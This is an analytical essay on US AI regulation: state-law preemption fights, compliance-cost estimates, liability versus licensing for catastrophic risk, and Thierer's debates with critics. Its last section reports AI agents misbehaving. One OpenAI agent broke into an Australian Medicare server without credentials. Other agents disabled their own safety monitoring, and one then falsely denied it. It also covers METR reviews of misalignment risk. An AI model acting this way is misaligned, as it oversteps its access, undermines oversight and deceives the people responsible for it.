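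He cites Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, on costs. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, began with California's privacy rules, which require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. The state's economists estimated that an assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to make their own estimates in the role of a compliance officer. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT 90 to 250. All three gave much higher costs for later years than the state did, and Rinehart suspects that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs.

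They may well do so, and Rinehart cites a government audit that found large errors in official estimates of paperwork. But the chatbots' estimates were not based on observing how any company complied, and the chatbots were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence. Rinehart calls the chatbots' estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

His published long-run totals also don't follow from the state figures he quotes. Using the state's numbers, he values ten years of risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the figures he quotes are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which adds up to at most $765 million over ten years, even before discounting. His total for the rules on automated decisions looks too high by a similar factor. He may have used an input he doesn't mention.

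Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, applied the chatbot method to AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in hiring, housing, credit and many other areas. Estimates from four chatbots of the ten-year cost per firm ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. The total for the whole economy may run into the trillions even if only 5 percent of companies have to comply, but Rinehart admits that these totals overstate the real impact. The estimates he collected from public bodies are more useful. For example, the University of California's health system expected initial costs of $42 million and ongoing costs of about $24 million.

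The same method produces much less alarming estimates for New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year, or about one full-time employee, and were usually lower after that. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford this.

Each of these figures covers the cost of one law, so none measures the cost of a patchwork. The case for preemption depends on the extra cost of each additional law, which may be small if states copy each other. Business groups have trouble isolating that cost too. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce puts the cost to a small Californian business at nearly $16,000 a year, but that figure includes privacy and cybersecurity rules. Costs may also fall, since *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI could do some of the compliance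 work.

### The ten-year ban in H.R. 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to H.R. 1, the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The text, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because the ban applied to enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as blocked new ones.

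The H.R. 1 moratorium was narrower than Thierer's proposal in that it restrained only the states and left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate, but it was broader in most other respects. Lichfield thought that Thierer had meant to cover only rules on AI developers, whereas H.R. 1 would also have removed most rules on how people use AI. This slightly understates the scope of Thierer's proposal, since by April 2025 he also wanted a moratorium to cover Colorado-style discrimination laws.

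Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained the moratorium's exemptions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and could charge reasonable fees based on cost. They could also enforce general laws that treated AI like any other system doing a comparable job. A consumer protection statute would therefore survive, but a special duty for companies using AI might not.

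Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. For example, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated lending decisions instead of banning AI-driven discrimination. Even this might not have worked, because the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, including those based on ordinary statistics. A state might therefore have had to apply the same rule to human loan officers. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the bill left "regulating" undefined and that courts might read it narrowly.

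On 21 May Thierer urged a House subcommittee to adopt a moratorium. He argued that it would give innovators "some breathing space", according to R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The House passed H.R. 1 the next day.

Republicans had used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, but they couldn't get a majority for the measure. Gundani (2025), in *AI Regulation and Federalism*, describes opposition from 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who wanted states to remain free to protect their residents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz. Thierer welcomed that version, but Blackburn then turned against it. She wanted Congress to pass online safety and privacy laws before it stopped states from acting.

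On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once the deal collapsed. But the moratorium had failed to win a majority in a Senate that its supporters controlled.

### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new preemption language, and the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* says they planned to attach it to the annual defence spending bill. Some Republican state officials joined the opposition, and the attempt failed.

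On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt state ones, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

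A president can't repeal a state law, so each of these measures depends on someone else. The task force has to persuade judges, and its commerce argument is not easy to make after the pork case. The FCC and FTC can preempt state laws only as far as Congress has authorised them to. The order limits the funding condition to what federal law allows. It exempts child safety laws, data centre rules and states' own purchases of AI only from the legislation that the White House was to draft, not from the task force's lawsuits.

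The order could still pressure states that wanted to avoid a lawsuit or keep their broadband money. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the White House also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

### Congress, agencies and courts in 2026

The order had produced no court ruling against a state AI law by late November 2026. The closest test was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the state's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May with a milder one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but they were probably not the only reason for the change, since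 Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 because of its cost and confusing provisions.

The FTC's statement was due in March. In July the agency voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, which argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

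In March the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The most detailed answer came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements.

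Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standards into a maximum. He worried that states couldn't respond to new dangers for three years, however good the federal rules were at the start.

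Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By November Trahan went further and proposed to let stronger state laws stand. That would give up most of the uniformity that companies wanted from preemption, and someone would have to decide which of two different laws is stronger.

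Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states had enacted them so far that year. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

### Uses, experiments and missing federal rules

Lichfield accepted a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain AI developers but thought these were a tiny minority of state AI laws. Most restricted particular uses, such as deepfakes in political campaigns or racial discrimination in hiring software. He compared them to speed limits, which regulate drivers rather than carmakers. By September 2025 Thierer had called the distinction between development and use a helpful way to divide federal and state roles. But he still wanted states to address harmful uses mainly by applying general laws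 after harm occurred, and Lichfield doubted that existing laws would cover every new harmful use.

State law has changed since Lichfield wrote. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. Thierer's narrower argument now has actual laws to apply to, though three laws on the same subjects are a fairly mild patchwork.

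Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, want states to test different rules to inform better federal policy. Lichfield similarly argues that if lawmakers want a learning period, 50 experiments would teach them more than none. By this reasoning, Wildavsky's case for trial and error counts against the moratorium. Thierer answers that a Californian experiment isn't confined to California, because companies may change their products everywhere. That is true of rules on how to build a model, but much less true of rules on how a local employer or police force uses one.

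Sanders and Schneier also point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local regulation. This comparison supports their case less than they think, because federal law preempts many state rules in those industries. Thierer cites the statute that stops states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. But this example doesn't support a moratorium without federal rules either, because the FDA regulates those devices, while H.R. 1 would have removed state AI rules without replacing them.

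Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has overridden state law before without substituting a new regime. When it stopped states from taxing internet access or regulating air fares, they argue, existing law covered what was left. The airline example supports them less than it seems to, because the Federal Aviation Administration went on regulating safety after Congress ended control of fares and routes. General law also has gaps for frontier models. A duty to report that a model has escaped its operators' control has no equivalent for ordinary software, so the exemption for technology-neutral laws would hardly have helped a state that wanted to impose one.

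*Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from Rinehart's newsletter Exformation, makes a more interesting case for preempting state laws before passing a federal one. It argues that Congress can avoid hard decisions while the states are acting, and that a pause on state laws, ideally of five years, would force it to act. But a pause could just as easily reduce the pressure on Congress. Companies now ask for a federal law partly because they dislike the state ones, and they might be content without one if the state laws were suspended.

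PFF's Digital Age Communications Act avoided this problem by pairing preemption with a federal regulator. The June 2026 draft resembles that plan more than H.R. 1 did, including in its use of state officials to enforce federal rules, though nothing shows that its drafters had PFF in mind. Thierer has also moved somewhat toward pairing preemption with federal oversight. In his September 2025 testimony, he supported having CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, perhaps with more authority and money, and was open to federal transparency rules. He had earlier backed H.R. 1 without any of these measures.

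Philip Weiser, who helped write PFF's plan for dividing power between Washington and the states, later opposed FCC preemption of state AI laws as Colorado's attorney general. His duty to defend the state's laws may explain part of this change in position. The two positions are consistent, though, because PFF's plan relied on Congress to pass a statute, and the FCC would have been acting without one on AI.

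### The price of a deal

In June 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. One was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had wanted Congress to pass before it limited the states. Josh Withrow and Thierer rejected the deal in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They argued that the bills would put government in charge of how platforms present speech and would push companies into checking users' ages. Thierer had opposed mandatory age checks since his time at PFF.

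They also expected to gain little from the concession. The deal might produce "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place and add federal ones on top. Their position is consistent, but it makes preemption harder to achieve, because a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate has to offer something to senators who don't already want preemption.

After the Democrats won the midterms in November, Thierer expected no comprehensive federal AI law from the new Congress. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he predicted that Congress would prefer investigations and subpoenas, and that the states would keep adding to the patchwork of AI laws, which would especially hurt small application developers and open-source AI. He expected the most growth in laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, followed by a new class of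 rules for robots. Most of these would govern how people use AI, an area where Lichfield had wanted to let the states legislate freely.

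## Whether after-the-fact remedies can handle catastrophic AI risk

Thierer's preference for acting after harm occurs depends on people being able to learn from their mistakes, as Wildavsky thought they usually could. Critics reply that people must survive a mistake to learn from it. People harmed by a biased hiring tool can sue, and the employer can then fix the tool. But no court could undo the harm if an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus or permanently escaped its operators' control. Critics also argue that because a lawsuit can take only what a company has, the threat of one may do little to prevent the largest harms.

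### What a company can't pay for

The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell developed the second objection long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

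For frontier models, the considerations for choosing between liability and regulation point in different directions. Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, which favours liability. Running costs also favour it slightly, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator needs staff every year. Whether victims would sue depends on the harm. They could probably trace a cyberattack to a particular model more easily than the effects of widespread misinformation. Liability does worst on the developer's ability to pay for the harm.

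*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the underlying model. A company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum, so it takes the right amount of care. But if its assets A are smaller than h, it minimises x + p(x)A instead, as though the accident could do only A in damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

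Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would spare society $10 billion in expected harm, but the company would be spending $1 billion to avoid $100 million in expected liability, which would leave it $900 million worse off.

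The result depends on the company's size. At the same odds, a company worth more than $100 billion would buy the safeguard, since 1% of its value would exceed the price. So the problem is less severe for Google than for a start-up. But much of a developer's market value reflects investors' expectations of future profits, which might vanish after a disaster, leaving less for the victims to collect.

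Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, pointed out in Noema that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to limit the harm further. For example, a cheap measure that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would be worth nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way. Its executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including the risk that it could kill them. But they would bear a tiny share of the total harm, and they and their investors would get much of the gain from moving quickly.

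None of this makes regulation better than liability in general. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that regulators also get the level of care wrong, because they lack information, and that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. This analysis counts against relying only on lawsuits for catastrophic risk, but it is not enough to justify licensing.

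### Weil's repair

Weil accepts the judgment-proof problem but thinks lawmakers could adapt liability to deal with it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) begins with harms a company could pay for. Under current law, a victim usually has to show that some reasonable precaution would have prevented the injury, and courts don't treat "don't build the system" as one. Weil would apply strict liability to some AI harms, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. American law already does this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

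For harms too large to pay for, Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Economists already have a related use for them. Shavell explains that if victims hold a company liable in only one case out of four, courts should multiply the damages by four, so that the company expects to pay for all the harm it does. Multiplying damages wouldn't work for a trillion-dollar accident, because the company couldn't pay even the original sum. Weil would therefore charge the company earlier, when it causes a smaller, related accident, and include in the award the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

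Suppose the same weakness has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first, and that the $1 billion safeguard would prevent both. If the company expects to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, its expected liability rises from $100 million to about $1.1 billion, and it buys the safeguard. (Making it pay for the catastrophe's full expected harm would require an award of nearly $50 billion, which it couldn't pay.) But if the chance of a small accident is only 2%, even an award that took everything the company owned would add just $200 million to its expected liability, and it wouldn't buy the safeguard.

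Weil concedes that his framework wouldn't work very well where "warning shots", small accidents that precede the large one, are rare. He adds that it could backfire, because a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. He would therefore tie the award to how much precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

Weil's remedy would require courts to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, which is a lot to ask. Thierer distrusts regulators who make such predictions, and courts would have to make them too, though later and with an actual accident to study. Punitive damages also currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't occur, so Weil thinks legislation is a likelier route than the courts. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that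 developers might move to countries with weaker rules, that lawsuits have little influence on governments, and that liability may not fully correct for races between companies.

He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it, so the requirement would work much like licensing, with an insurer instead of an agency giving approval.

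It is unclear whether any insurer would agree to cover catastrophic AI risk. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil explain that insurers have no past losses from which to set a price, and that one AI catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital. They propose catastrophe bonds instead, in which investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, and investors wanted a return of 10% to 14%, the bonds would raise roughly $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 0.05% of a trillion-dollar loss. The bonds' prices would be more useful than the money raised, since a developer with worse safety practices would pay more.

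Thierer's proposed learning period moratorium would rule out some of these repairs. It would block open-ended liability for algorithms, which probably covers much of what Weil has in mind. Anyone who relies on after-the-fact remedies has a reason to want strong ones, but Thierer mostly wants to keep the existing ones. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a stronger objection to his position than to Weil's.

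### Thierer's reply to Bostrom

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, answers the irreversibility objection mainly by discussing the work of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. Bostrom wrote that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". He proposed slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, rather than stopping technology altogether. He also listed means of control, including limits on dangerous information and materials and, most controversially, surveillance strong enough to stop a destructive act before it happened.

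Thierer hardly disputes that nobody learns from a fatal mistake, but he argues that the proposed controls wouldn't work and would create dangers of their own. A worldwide surveillance system would need every government's consent, rogue states and terrorists would evade it, and whoever ran it could use it to impose global tyranny. Because the same research often has good and bad uses, the system would also have to watch scientists doing useful work, which might discourage the development of the protective technologies that Bostrom wanted to speed up.

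He makes a similar argument about pauses and treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. If a country did stop developing AI, a hostile rival might overtake it, which would replace one danger with another. Enforcing a ban by sabotage or military force could start a war.

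This is a good argument against a world AI authority but a weaker one against a domestic rule for frontier models, which needs neither global surveillance nor Russia's consent. Thierer would answer that such a rule only lets other countries take the lead. How quickly that would happen depends partly on whether governments can control computing power, and his evidence on this point is weak. He writes that people can do AI research on ordinary consumer hardware, but he cites a 2016 article, from before frontier models needed enormous data centres. He also mentions American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which make sense only if chips are worth controlling.

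Instead of global control, Thierer recommends soft law, meaning norms, professional standards and voluntary agreements that no court enforces. Governments would keep talking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over their Cold War hotline. Small groups of friendly countries would agree on principles, and developers would report new dangers. An international body might audit AI systems and award seals of approval. Thierer recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected human life to end within the century unless one government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't show that the odds of survival were good, let alone that they will be good next time.

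Thierer allows exceptions. In 2020 he wrote that soft law sometimes "simply will not cut it", and that hard law would still be needed for risks of sufficient scope, severity and probability. In the 2023 study, he applies a looser test to autonomous weapons. He calls their risks "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and accepts that some precautionary regulation may be necessary, without asking whether the harm is probable or immediate.

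So the disagreement is largely about whether frontier AI meets Thierer's test, and how probable a harm has to be. A 1% risk is not "highly probable" and would fail the strictest version of the test, yet in the example above it justified spending up to $10 billion on prevention. Thierer could fairly answer that nobody can measure such a probability, and that multiplying a guess by a trillion dollars can justify almost any restriction. That is a real problem with the calculation, but treating an unmeasured risk as zero is also a guess.

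### The Brookings debate

On 14 September 2023, Thierer discussed these questions with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who had co-written the main academic paper proposing licences for frontier models. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), they agreed more than their published work would suggest.

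Hadfield wanted registration before licensing, because she thought nobody yet knew what the licensing requirements should be. Under her proposal, nobody could sell or use one of the largest models until its developer had registered it with a national agency and disclosed its size, training data, known capabilities and the tests it had undergone. The agency could withdraw a registration, for instance if the developer supplied the model to a forbidden user. It would work out licensing rules as it learned more.

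Hendrycks was most worried about malicious use and competition. He thought developers would like to be more careful but couldn't, because a cautious company would fall behind a reckless one. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI wanting a stronger focus on safety but then behaved fairly similarly under the same pressures. If he is right, voluntary standards fail even when everyone means well, and companies need a rule that also binds their rivals. This argument directly challenges soft law, and Thierer didn't really answer it.

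Thierer warned of an "all-out war on computation" and said that regulators should look at what AI systems do rather than how developers design them. He again listed the agencies already at work. But he said that self-regulation wouldn't be enough and that he was "all right with certain types of registration". He also thought some transparency was practical, with limits to protect trade secrets and security, and expected the AI debates to settle on it. He seems to have been largely right, given the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed.

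They disagreed more sharply about computing power and about what governments can see. Thierer argued that American limits would achieve little because China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the United States only 118. Hendrycks replied that most of the ranked machines had the wrong kind of chip, and that American companies dominated the chips used for AI, which gave Washington a real means of control. Hadfield complained that private companies were building models that university researchers could neither reproduce nor test. Thierer said he couldn't think of a technology that had been studied more thoroughly before it spread. They may both have been right, since people can discuss AI at length in public while outsiders know little about a particular unreleased model.

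### What happened in 2026

More evidence was available three years later. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving. The case that caused the most trouble with a government took place in Australia.

On 18 June an OpenAI model was researching the cost of Australian public healthcare, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). It found a way to make a Medicare statistics server run its instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) describes three other government systems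 as potentially compromised. The government and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the timeline. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing past activity after another incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public inbox. Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026), and OpenAI agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it then took nearly four more weeks to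 report it. The government's agency read the email the next day but waited until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays in Canberra.

Thierer's side can fairly count this breach as an ordinary, correctable error. The known harm was small, the company found the problem and disclosed it, and the Australian government could investigate under existing law. The breach does not show that a catastrophe is probable.

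Critics can fairly reply that after-the-fact remedies begin only when somebody notices the harm. Shavell thinks liability works best when victims naturally notice what has happened to them, but here the victim learned of the breach from the company responsible. A faster or more destructive failure might not have allowed a two-month delay. The delay is good evidence for a legal duty to report incidents promptly, but much weaker evidence for licensing, because a test before release might not have caught this behaviour. The incident is also the kind of warning shot that Weil's plan depends on, but it caused so little harm that a court would have to base nearly the whole award on disasters that didn't happen.

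A later disclosure is harder for Thierer's side to dismiss. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. Learning from error depends on such monitoring, so a fault that weakens it is worse than its immediate effects suggest.

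The best outside evidence on probability comes from METR, a group that evaluates advanced models. In August Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, in which it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions where much depends on it. METR reviewed that part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), and its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

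METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found a similar gap in Anthropic's February report. It concluded that the company didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research.

Thierer can point out that an independent and fairly critical reviewer still judged the risk to be low, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for emergency controls. The reviews also show that soft law can be useful, since Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the earlier one. The critics can answer that limited capability is a poor safeguard when developers are spending heavily to increase it. If METR is right, the risk could rise with the next few models, perhaps without the developer noticing.

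Thierer accepts hard law once a severe risk becomes probable, so his own test requires someone to be able to tell when that has happened. A purely harm-based system gives nobody that job before the harm occurs. In 2025 he supported having CAISI oversee frontier models, which would partly fill this gap if CAISI could require access to a model before its release.
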